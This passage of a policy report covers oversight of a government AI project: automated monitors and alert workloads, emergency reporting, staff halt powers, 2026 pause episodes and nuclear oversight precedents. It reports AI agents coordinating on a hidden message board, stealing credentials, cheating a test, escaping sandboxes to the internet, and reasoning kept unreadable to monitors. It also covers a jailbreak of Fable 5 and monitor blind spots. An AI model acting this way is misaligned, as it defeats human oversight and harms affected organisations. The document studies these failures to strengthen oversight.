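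The trend may continue for commercial reasons. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the monitoring of reasoning valuable but "fragile".

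A state with the only domestic project could set such a standard by itself. The Board could refuse to approve pre-training for any design whose reasoning people could not read, although this would sacrifice some efficiency.

### Too many alerts

Even an accurate automated reviewer can overwhelm the people who check its alerts with false alarms, because dangerous actions are so rare. Suppose a project runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic has reported, and each takes 200 actions a day, for a total of six million. If the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions, it produces about 6,000 false alarms a day.

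Now suppose that one action in ten million is dangerous and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of these. There would be 0.6 dangerous actions a day on average, and the reviewer would catch 0.54, or about one every two days. Only about one alert in 11,000 would be real. At ten minutes for each alert, people would spend 1,000 hours a day checking alerts. This would take about 175 people working five-day, 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness.

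The next table shows what would happen if the project changed this design. All the figures are illustrative.

| Design | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Reviewers needed | Average time between missed dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 175 | 17 days |
| Detection rises to 99 per cent | 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 175 | 167 days |
| Stricter rule flags 0.01 per cent of harmless actions but catches only 60 per cent of dangerous ones | 600 | 1 in 1,700 | 18 | 4 days |
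| Second automated reviewer dismisses 95 per cent of false alerts and 5 per cent of real ones | 300 | 1 in 600 | 9 | 11 days |

Better detection prevents many more misses but hardly changes the workload. The stricter rule cuts the staff by 90 per cent, but the project would then miss a dangerous action about every four days. Adding a second reviewer looks like the best compromise, but it works this well only if the second reviewer can recognise the dangers that the first one flags. If both are versions of the same model, they may have the same blind spots, and the second could dismiss a real alert.

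Ten minutes per alert may also be far too short. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, with the help of roughly $400,000 worth of AI services. The AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. If each of the 300 alerts in the last row of the table took two hours to examine, the project would need 105 reviewers instead of nine.

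#### What real alert rates suggest

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced a much more manageable number of alerts. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of work sessions over five months and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level. At the same rate, 30,000 agents each completing one session a day would produce at most three moderate alerts a day for people to examine.

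This monitor judged whole sessions instead of single actions, which explains part of the difference. But a monitor can also raise few alerts because it misses a lot. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others. That is a useful check, although employees can report only what they notice.

Dangerous behaviour is also spread very unevenly. In AISI's exercise, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents joined the same attack within days. A project could therefore see only false alarms for weeks and then face thousands of real ones at once. Staff would need a way to group related alerts, or they could spend the first hours of an emergency closing them one by one.

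This unevenness can help a project decide what to monitor most closely. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Closer monitoring of long attempts at unsolved tasks would have covered most of this behaviour with much less effort than watching everything equally.

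### The person who examines the alert

On 27 June, the automated part of OpenAI's chain worked, and staff traced the alert to the right test. They also learned that agents were using the store as a message board, and still let the test continue. OpenAI does not fully explain why, but scanning a network may not look very strange during a test of hacking skills.

A reviewer needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear, such as the 30-minute limit OpenAI adopted in August. OpenAI is also building software that stops a test if nobody answers an alert.

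On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something serious. If notification and review had each taken 30 minutes, the test would have stopped by about 13:03, before agents stole the credentials at 14:43.

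Reviewers also need practice with realistic cases. The project could plant harmless examples of dangerous behaviour in the logs without warning the reviewers on duty, then record how many they find and how quickly. If they found 27 out of 30, the project could be 95 per cent confident that they would find between about 73 and 98 per cent of similar cases. Regular tests would also give reviewers a reason to keep taking alerts seriously after thousands of false ones.

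### An emergency channel to the President

Most alerts should go only to the reviewers, with a regular summary for the auditors and the risk monitoring team. Summaries of near misses would help the risk team improve its estimates. A few alerts would need to reach the country's leaders immediately, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special channel for them, modelled on the Critical Information Communications system, or CRITIC, which US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials.

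The United States developed CRITIC in the late 1950s because warnings were travelling too slowly. A 1957 study looked at reports on a crisis between Turkey and Syria and on Soviet military activity. It found that critical items took nine and a half hours on average to reach the White House, and many took more than 24 hours, according to *Notes on Critic System*, a declassified account published by the CIA.

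President Eisenhower set a much stricter target in August 1958, requiring critical messages to arrive within ten minutes of someone recognising them as critical. NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President* calls this target bold because no existing communications network could meet it. In 1953, even the fastest handling had taken five or six hours from interception. In April 1959, the Secretary of Defense told the CIA's director that the system was still some way from substantial completion (Department of Defense, *Letter to Honorable Allen W. Dulles*, 1959).

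Even so, Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the average delivery time fell to under an hour in the system's first year. Much of that improvement may have come from clearer priorities and procedures, because the network was unfinished. An AI project could make similar gains before it had perfect equipment.

The most detailed public description of CRITIC dates from 1979, so the system may have changed. Any government official could then write a message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could send it to its final recipients. The NSA's automated system delivered it to all of them at once and interrupted less urgent traffic. Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors write messages too, since many of the project's technical staff might work for private companies. She suggests that the NSA could run the new channel and deliver each message to the President and the relevant project teams at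 once.

If a serious alert goes to the Board, auditors and risk team at the same time, one person's misjudgement cannot stop it from reaching the others. This addresses one of the failures at OpenAI. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although staff below them had found it.

The NSA has the right experience, but it might also want to use the project's model for its own cyber operations. It would then control the alarm for a system it relied on. To avoid this conflict, the channel could automatically send every message once a staff member has written it, with a copy to the auditors.

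#### Deciding what counts as an emergency

CRITIC's ten-minute limit starts when someone recognises that a message is critical. At OpenAI, most of the delay came before that point. The company received its first security alert on 27 June and took until 20 July to connect its agents to the break-in. Delivering the final message in ten minutes instead of several hours would have made very little difference.

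The project would therefore need a short list of events that staff must report without first deciding how serious they are. OpenAI is preparing something similar, with planned triggers that include an agent's attempt to bypass a security boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security controls. Under a rule like this, responders would have sent the 27 June alert to senior leaders, because they already knew about the message board.

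The list has to be short. If staff sent even one in a thousand of the 6,000 daily alerts through the emergency channel, the President would receive six a day and would soon stop reading them. For example, unauthorised messages between agents might go to the Board and the auditors, while the President would hear only about a model that had reached systems outside the site.

#### Drills

The State Department runs regular exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated CRITIC message in under ten minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the project could base its emergency drills on these.

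A drill for an AI project should start with a staged event in the logs, because a drill that starts later would test only the quickest part of the process. Observers could time how long the automated reviewer takes to flag the event, how long a person takes to understand it, and how long each recipient takes to reply to the warning. Some drills should happen at night or while the main network is down. If the project's data centre has no outside connections, staff will also need to practise carrying the warning to a separate terminal.

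### What classification does to an alarm

Secrecy limits who can read an alarm and who can check the project's response, but it doesn't have to slow the alarm, since CRITIC carries classified messages.

The first difficulty is finding suitable reviewers. If an agent is working on a secret intelligence problem, the log of its work contains the same secrets. Only people with clearance for that subject can read it, and they may belong to the team that wants the work finished. OpenAI's leaders failed to learn what their own responders knew, even though no classification rule prevented the responders from telling them. Such gaps would be more likely in a project that restricts information to those who need it.

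One solution is to separate the alarm from the details of the task. A first message could give only the model, the limit it broke, the time and whether staff have stopped the model. People with the right clearance would then receive the full record. The project would have to clear some reviewers, auditors and Board members for every subject before work on it began, so that nobody had to wait for clearance during an emergency. The law could also forbid the project's managers from withholding an alarm from the Board or the auditors on the grounds that it is classified. Staff who thought their leaders were ignoring an alarm would also need protected ways to object.

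Outside investigators would find it harder to judge what had happened in a government project than at a company. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 extracts from the models' reasoning. But METR could still tell readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A government could classify the entire incident and prevent investigators from revealing even that they had been there.

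Secrecy could do the most harm to the organisations that a model attacks. After its incident, AISI contacted the people affected and worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind. OpenAI confirmed its link to the Hugging Face break-in by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. It had found Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

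Officials on a secret project might refuse to make that comparison, because doing so would reveal that their model existed and had escaped. Another security agency could pass on a warning without naming the source, but would have to act quickly. Hugging Face had to discover the attack by itself, and it published its first account three days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test.

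## Stopping and restarting the project

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any member of the technical staff, however junior, to be able to stop a training run immediately. More senior people would then decide whether it should stay stopped.

### The proposed timeline

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | A worker demands a halt, and a designated contact stops the training run. |
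| Within an hour | The worker justifies the halt in writing to the auditors and the risk monitoring team. A longer halt needs a more senior person's approval. |
| Several hours later | If the danger looks credible, the case goes to the Board and a designated senior official in the executive branch. |
| No fixed limit | The Board decides whether to extend the halt or let the team resume. |

Hastings-Woodhouse gives these times as examples. One worker could start a halt, but resuming after a long one would require an approved safety case and a supermajority of the Board. If the Board had five members and required four votes, any two of them could keep the run stopped.

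To stop the model, a worker needs help only from the contact. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid the model while on duty, so that it could not talk them out of stopping it. A colleague whom the model had already persuaded could still influence the contact, so it would be safer if the contact had to carry out every request to stop the model without judging it. The project would also need a deputy on duty at all hours, in case the contact was asleep or unreachable.

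Hastings-Woodhouse thinks stopping one run is technically simple and expects permissions to cause most of the delay. Events in 2026 suggest the technical side needs testing too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed in connection with the September escape.

Stopping a training run leaves other copies of the model in use. If the danger comes from a model that staff already use, the contact must also be able to stop that use.

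### An order from the President

Leaders may learn of some dangers before the technical staff do. For example, a foreign government might threaten the United States because it fears the project is close to success. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let the President order an immediate halt to training without anyone else's agreement.

The President could not have a remote off switch, because she wants the data centre to have no connection to outside networks. She would have to give the shutdown order to the contact on duty, who would carry it out on site.

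The contact would need to know that the order was genuine, or a rival who could imitate the President's voice might stop the project with a phone call. Harris and Harris raise the possibility of codes and keys like those for nuclear weapons, and checks for signs that someone in the chain of command is acting under duress. The check on a halt order should be quick, since obeying a false one would probably delay the project by a few hours, but the check on a restart order should be much stricter.

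Hastings-Woodhouse does not explain who would end a halt that the President had ordered. Her Board judges only technical safety, so it might find a run safe while a diplomatic crisis that led to the halt continued. The simplest rule would require both the President and the Board to agree to end the halt.

### Where the idea comes from

Airlines developed Crew Resource Management after several fatal accidents in the 1970s. It includes assertiveness training for junior crew members, because simulations and real accidents showed that poor communication, particularly from junior to senior staff, often causes crashes. The lesson applies well to an AI project, where a researcher who has never practised contradicting a director may stay silent in an emergency even if the rules allow them to object. But the captain still commands the aircraft, so aviation is a better precedent for training junior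 staff to speak up than for letting them stop the work.

Toyota goes further by letting anyone on its production line pull an "Andon" cord if they suspect a problem with safety or quality, which stops production while staff deal with it. Colleagues can usually inspect a faulty car part and agree on what is wrong. But an AI researcher might stop a run because of a strange passage in the model's reasoning, and experts could still disagree a month later about whether it mattered. Staff would then find it hard to learn which alarms were worth raising. Toyota also designs equipment to stop automatically when it detects a fault. An AI project could copy this more easily, at least for faults that software can measure, such as too much data leaving a cluster.

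Stop-work authority, common in construction and manufacturing, lets workers refuse hazardous tasks without punishment. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that federal law does not establish it by name, but that *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980) protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. That protection covers only the worker's own tasks, so an AI contractor could use it to refuse to work on a training run but not to stop the run. Congress would have to create that power.

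A builder who refuses to climb unsafe scaffolding has an obvious personal reason, whereas an AI researcher who calls for a halt may be protecting strangers from a danger that colleagues doubt, while harming their own career. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using a hidden message board and still advised that the test could continue, so a right to halt it would have helped only if someone had wanted to use it.

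### False alarms and sabotage

If everyone has the right to halt the project, so do spies and employees who oppose it. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage they could do by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour.

Suppose the project has 500 technical workers, and each calls one unnecessary halt every two years. That makes 250 halts a year. If each lasted an hour, the project would lose about 3 per cent of its training time. A saboteur who called a halt every working day would cause about the same loss, and colleagues would soon notice the pattern.

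Forged evidence is a bigger threat, because it could convince the Board to stop the project for weeks. Reviewing the alarm before the halt would not solve this, since the same evidence might fool the reviewer.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which workers send a pause request to the auditors or the risk monitoring team, who must review it within a short time. Whether this is safe depends on how quickly a model could do serious harm. In the Hugging Face incident, agents took about four hours to develop a way to cheat the whole test, so a one-hour review might have been fast enough. It would be too slow for a model that improved itself far beyond human ability within minutes. She calls this possibility speculative but does not think anyone has ruled it out, and concludes that the most cautious policy is to let all staff stop the run immediately.

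As a compromise, each halt request could take effect automatically unless a named reviewer rejected it within, say, ten minutes. This would filter out obvious mistakes without letting an absent reviewer block a halt. The project could use this rule for its weaker models and allow immediate halts for any model close to a halt threshold.

### How real stops worked in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in August and again in September. Help Net Security attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Tribune reported the end of the September pause in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

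The US government had already intervened in June, when it restricted access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed its next model, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes.

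| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Who decided | Duration | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, so Anthropic cut off everyone | 18 days before the government lifted controls on Fable 5; 14 for some Mythos 5 users | A new safety filter, government tests and closer cooperation |
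| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning for models OpenAI meant to release | OpenAI | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Stronger barriers and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days | Repairs after escape tests, tighter network limits, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
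| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted stronger safeguards | Pre-training of its next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security to satisfy the company in January |

Anthropic also stopped some work in August, though less is known about how it decided to do so. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, a month after disclosing its models' three breaches, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

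As far as is known, company leaders or government officials ordered all of these stops. The stops are useful evidence about scope and restarting, but they do not test Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to let junior staff stop a run.

#### The government's order

The government showed it could stop access to a model within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the models' release, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models late that evening. The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

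It is less clear that the stop prevented much harm. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same software faults Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong before and after the fix.

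Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the dispute to one safety filter, which Anthropic tuned to block the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic says the filter works in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. A fix this narrow may suit a minor fault, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches for bad behaviour can make it worse, for example by teaching a model to deceive. A Board should therefore ask whether a repair fixed the cause or only the example that people noticed.

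Nobody had published a threshold for stopping Fable 5 or a test it had to pass to return. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Secretary set conditions and Anthropic accepted them, but that the politics behind the decision remain unclear. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. A state project could usefully copy this by restarting in stages, beginning with a few low-risk uses.

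#### OpenAI's two restarts

OpenAI stopped only some of its work in August. It resumed smaller training runs and tests first, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI started the largest run on 28 August.

Less than a month later, another model reached the internet. The August work had included attempts to break into OpenAI's own research environments, but the company had not closed the gap that this model used.

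OpenAI had better evidence for its second restart. In its escape tests, AI agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these problems before it resumed training. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

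Even so, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then, training had been running again for three weeks. A state project could avoid this by requiring its Board to wait for outside testers' reports before voting on a restart.

#### Anthropic's planned delay

Anthropic's November delay shows that a developer can stop without waiting for an accident. The company moved technical staff to safety and security work and, according to UNN, fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

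Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. This resembles the permission checkpoint that Hastings-Woodhouse wants before a model takes part in AI research, but the wait ends after 14 days even if no one has shown the model to be safe.

### The pressure to continue

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion. Amodei acknowledged that the delays were costly.

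Anthropic had already dropped its formal promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, in a new safety policy adopted in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new policy, the decision to pause therefore depends on competition as well as danger.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

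A state project would have no shareholders, but it would have the same foreign rivals as a private company. Harris and Harris want a large lead over China partly because it would leave more time to learn how to control superintelligence. They also want the project to be able to halt if control looks too difficult, if there is a serious security breach, or if oversight is about to fail. The project can halt and stay ahead while the lead lasts. With a six-month lead, it could stop for three months and still be ahead, as long as nobody had stolen its model.

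Deciding whether to stop is hardest when a serious warning arrives after the project has lost its lead. Harris and Harris accept that continuing without the means to control the AI could create more problems than it solves, but most of their plan depends on staying ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse is willing to give up the race, which is safer if the danger is real, but how much would be lost by stopping depends on whether China would stop too.

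This pressure will increase as AI speeds up research. UNN reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. At twice the normal pace, a six-week halt loses what would once have been 12 weeks of progress. At the 30-fold speed-up that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as an example, it would lose about three and a half years' worth. A leader who would accept a six-week halt today might refuse one then, even though mistakes would also spread faster.

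### What a long halt would require abroad

A halt of a few weeks could stay a domestic matter. If the Board saw no safe way to proceed for some time, the United States would have to make the disclosure to China that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, ideally with evidence of the abilities that caused concern. The government's wider foreign policy staff and the division that plans for crises would run these negotiations, rather than the Board.

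If American officials explained exactly how the model had become so capable, China might be able to build one like it, but if they explained too little, China could suspect that they were trying to trick it into slowing down. Demonstrating the model to Chinese experts without giving them access to the weights or training methods might persuade them while revealing less.

The crisis division would prepare for this conversation in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its plans to be as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general US plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. Besides a long halt, they would cover:

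- a nuclear-armed country threatening to attack because it thinks the project is about to give the United States a decisive advantage
- strong evidence that China has built general AI or is about to
- another state stealing the model's weights
- people inside the project using the model to seize power

Stopping the project would not be the right response to every threat. It might help to prevent an attack by a frightened rival, but it would not affect a stolen copy of the model and could give the thief time to catch up. People trying to seize power might control the contact who carries out halts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that this case might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, so someone outside the project would need a way to cut off its electricity.

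### Proving that the project has stopped

If either the United States or China agreed to stop, the other would want proof. Electricity use offers some evidence. Rivals could detect the project's energy use, so they would probably notice if the site shut down.

A partial halt is much harder to verify than a complete shutdown. Suppose a project with 100,000 chips stops training but keeps 10,000 running for safety research. Electricity use would fall sharply, but if each remaining chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could still reach Scher and colleagues' proposed limit for a training run in about three days. A complete shutdown, however, would also stop the research needed to make a restart safe.

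Hastings-Woodhouse proposes creating a team at one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on this problem. She suggests Sandia, which already researches remote sensing and verification. The team could study how to recognise a forbidden training run from its energy use and how to find undeclared data centres from a distance. It would not need the AI project's most sensitive secrets, so its staff could have lower security clearances and work with other countries.

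Rivals have cooperated on verification methods before. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking a nuclear testing treaty they had signed in 1974. Unlike a nuclear test, however, AI training produces no seismic signal and leaves no physical trace for inspectors to find.

One possible answer is to build the checks into the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse describes two designs from the RAND Corporation. With offline licensing, a chip works only if it has a valid licence. If licences lasted 30 days and the issuing body stopped renewing them, every licensed chip would stop within a month. The other design, "fixed set", lets chips connect only to a limited group of other chips, which makes it harder to assemble a large cluster. A more flexible proposal, FlexHEG, would let countries agree on rules and program chips to block forbidden work.

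No such chips existed in 2025. RAND expected them to take years. Harris and Harris did too, though they thought AI might speed up the work. FlexHEG's developers thought a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes in about 18 months. Even if that effort had begun in September 2025, when Hastings-Woodhouse published her report, the prototypes would not be ready until about March 2027. Manufacturers would then have to put the technology into new chips, and inspectors would still need to find and count the millions of older chips without it.

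## Who oversees a developer that is the state

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the Board approves safety cases, extends halts and refuses training runs. Any of these decisions could put its members in conflict with a President who wants the project finished. The United States has overseen nuclear work in several ways since 1945, and that history gives some idea of how long such a Board would stay independent.

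### The proposed Board

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the Board, because general AI would have many uses outside the military. The members would be technical experts who can judge a safety case. They would have the legal power to veto large training runs at a new scale of compute and the research uses of a finished model. They could also set reporting rules for the technical teams, and would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. Their remit would be limited to technical safety, partly to keep the Board from becoming a rival centre of power.

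Checkpoints and restarts would need a supermajority, but a simple majority would be enough for less risky, easily reversed decisions, such as approving a new evaluation technique or changing a reporting requirement.

Some decisions may be irreversible even if they look reversible. If three of five members voted to double a reporting threshold, the Board might not hear about a dangerous ability until the model already had it. A safer rule would let a simple majority tighten a requirement but only a supermajority loosen one.

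Choosing the experts would be contentious. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a strong publication record in machine learning does not prove that someone can judge catastrophic risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the field. Those who knew the concepts tended to see more risk. She would therefore look for members who understand these dangers specifically, for example at METR, Redwood Research or the government's own testing centre, CAISI.

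This method may select people who already favour stopping. Studying the risks may make experts more worried, or worried experts may be more likely to study them, and the survey cannot show which. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests including people who have tested defence technology, who might bring different assumptions.

### Nuclear precedents

Hastings-Woodhouse compares her Board with three nuclear bodies. The table adds a fourth, the Atomic Energy Commission.

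| Body | Who chooses the members | Access | Force of its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee (1945) | The Secretary of War, with the President's approval | Briefings from the people running the Manhattan Project | Advice only |
| Atomic Energy Commission (1946–1975) | The President, with Senate consent | Complete, since it ran the weapons programme | Binding on an industry that it also promoted |
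| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (since 1988) | The President, with Senate consent; members must be nuclear safety experts | A legal right to see facilities, staff and information | The Energy Department must respond but need not comply |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (since 1975) | The President, with Senate consent; no set qualifications | Inspection of the plants it licenses | Binding rules, orders and licences |
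| Proposed AI Board | Probably the President, with Senate consent | The same as on-site contractors | Binding on the project |

The Interim Committee advised the President on nuclear energy, starting with the use of the bomb against Japan. Four physicists advised the committee but were not full members. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that officials set up this panel partly to appease scientists who feared an arms race. Many project scientists disagreed with the panel's view on using the bomb, and some objected in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. She concludes that experts need full membership and binding votes.

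The Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of power, but its two jobs, promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety, conflicted. Congress separated them in 1974. Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a product of that split. An AI project would have the same conflict if one department had to both deliver the model and judge its safety.

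The split did much less to improve oversight of the weapons programme, which went to another agency and then to the Energy Department, which continued to judge its own safety. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) explains that the government shielded weapons production from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise output, and that workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm. Congress created the Safety Board only in 1988, 14 years after separating the regulator of civilian nuclear power from its promoter.

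The proposed AI Board would combine the NRC's power to give binding orders with the Safety Board's role of overseeing the government's own sites. The NRC's orders go mainly to power companies, and the Safety Board cannot give orders to the weapons sites it oversees. Congress set at least one partial precedent for combining the two when it required the Energy Department to seek an NRC licence for Yucca Mountain, a planned nuclear waste site in Nevada. However, a waste site is much easier to delay than a weapon or an AI model that officials think a rival is about to build.

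### How the two surviving bodies have fared

#### The Safety Board

The Safety Board should have five members and needs at least three for a quorum, the minimum for certain formal decisions. When its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, the board had not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic. Her departure left two members and no quorum (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). One of the two left in October, when his second term ended. A law passed for the 2020 fiscal year stops most members from staying on after their terms expire (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025).

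Patricia Lee was still the Safety Board's only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The campaign site nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) blames recent administrations of both parties for the empty seats. It adds that the board cannot issue formal recommendations without a quorum. The Energy Department is still legally required to answer new recommendations, but it is not receiving any.

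The Safety Board has also had trouble getting access. The law promises it "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information. In a July 2025 letter to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no refusals in the previous six months, but by summer 2026 it was reporting several. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board could not see unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases, among other things. The campaign group SRS Watch quotes a Seattle Times article in which the Board calls these denials "the most significant" in its history.

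The department delayed for months before the formal refusals. That April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained in a letter that the department had supplied only one of five overdue items in four months. It asked for either a plan to provide access or a formal refusal from the Energy Secretary. The Safety Board must report refusals to Congress, so a department can avoid a formal record by not answering. The law for an AI Board could treat any request as refused after, say, two days without an answer, and suspend the project's permission to train until the Board had what it needed.

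Congress had dealt with a similar dispute before. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, another campaign group, the Energy Department tried to restrict access through an internal order in 2018. Congress responded with a clearer law that limited the Secretary's power to withhold information that bears on safety, but a worse dispute still arose eight years later.

Even so, the Safety Board's staff can expose problems. In December 2026 the Board published a report on a fire involving highly radioactive material at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* describes an extinguisher that did not put the fire out and first responders whose badges lacked the designations needed to get through security. Emergency staff at a secret AI site could easily have the same problem. Publishing such findings is useful, but it would not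 stop a training run.

#### The NRC

The NRC has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. In 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, and another commissioner resigned. *The transformation of the NRC*, published by the American Nuclear Society, reports that the commission had only three members, the minimum for a quorum, for part of that year. More than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff also left, including many of its most senior technical experts.

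The NRC had all five commissioners again by the end of December, three Republicans and two Democrats, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The NRC is back to five commissioners* (2026). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that Douglas Weaver, one of the new commissioners, began another five-year term in June 2026. A President who wants reactors licensed has a reason to keep the seats filled because the industry needs the NRC's permission, whereas the Energy Department does not need permission from the Safety Board.

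Filling the seats does not guarantee independent advice, because a President can change the advice a commission receives without replacing any commissioners. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a November rule that limits the work of the NRC's expert committee on reactor safety. The rule follows a presidential order to cut the committee to the minimum that the law requires. Unless significant objections delay the rule, the committee will lose its right to propose a new regulation and to receive an answer within 90 days. The NRC's chairman argues that the change directs expertise to the issues where it matters most.

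### The President's power to remove members

For 90 years, Congress could try to protect the members of such commissions by letting the President dismiss them only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners because their service did not fit his priorities, and on 29 June the Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to do so.

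The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone. Officers who use that power must therefore answer to the President, who must be free to dismiss them. In the majority's view, the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice.

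The ruling directly covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which now look legally precarious. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI Board would lack.

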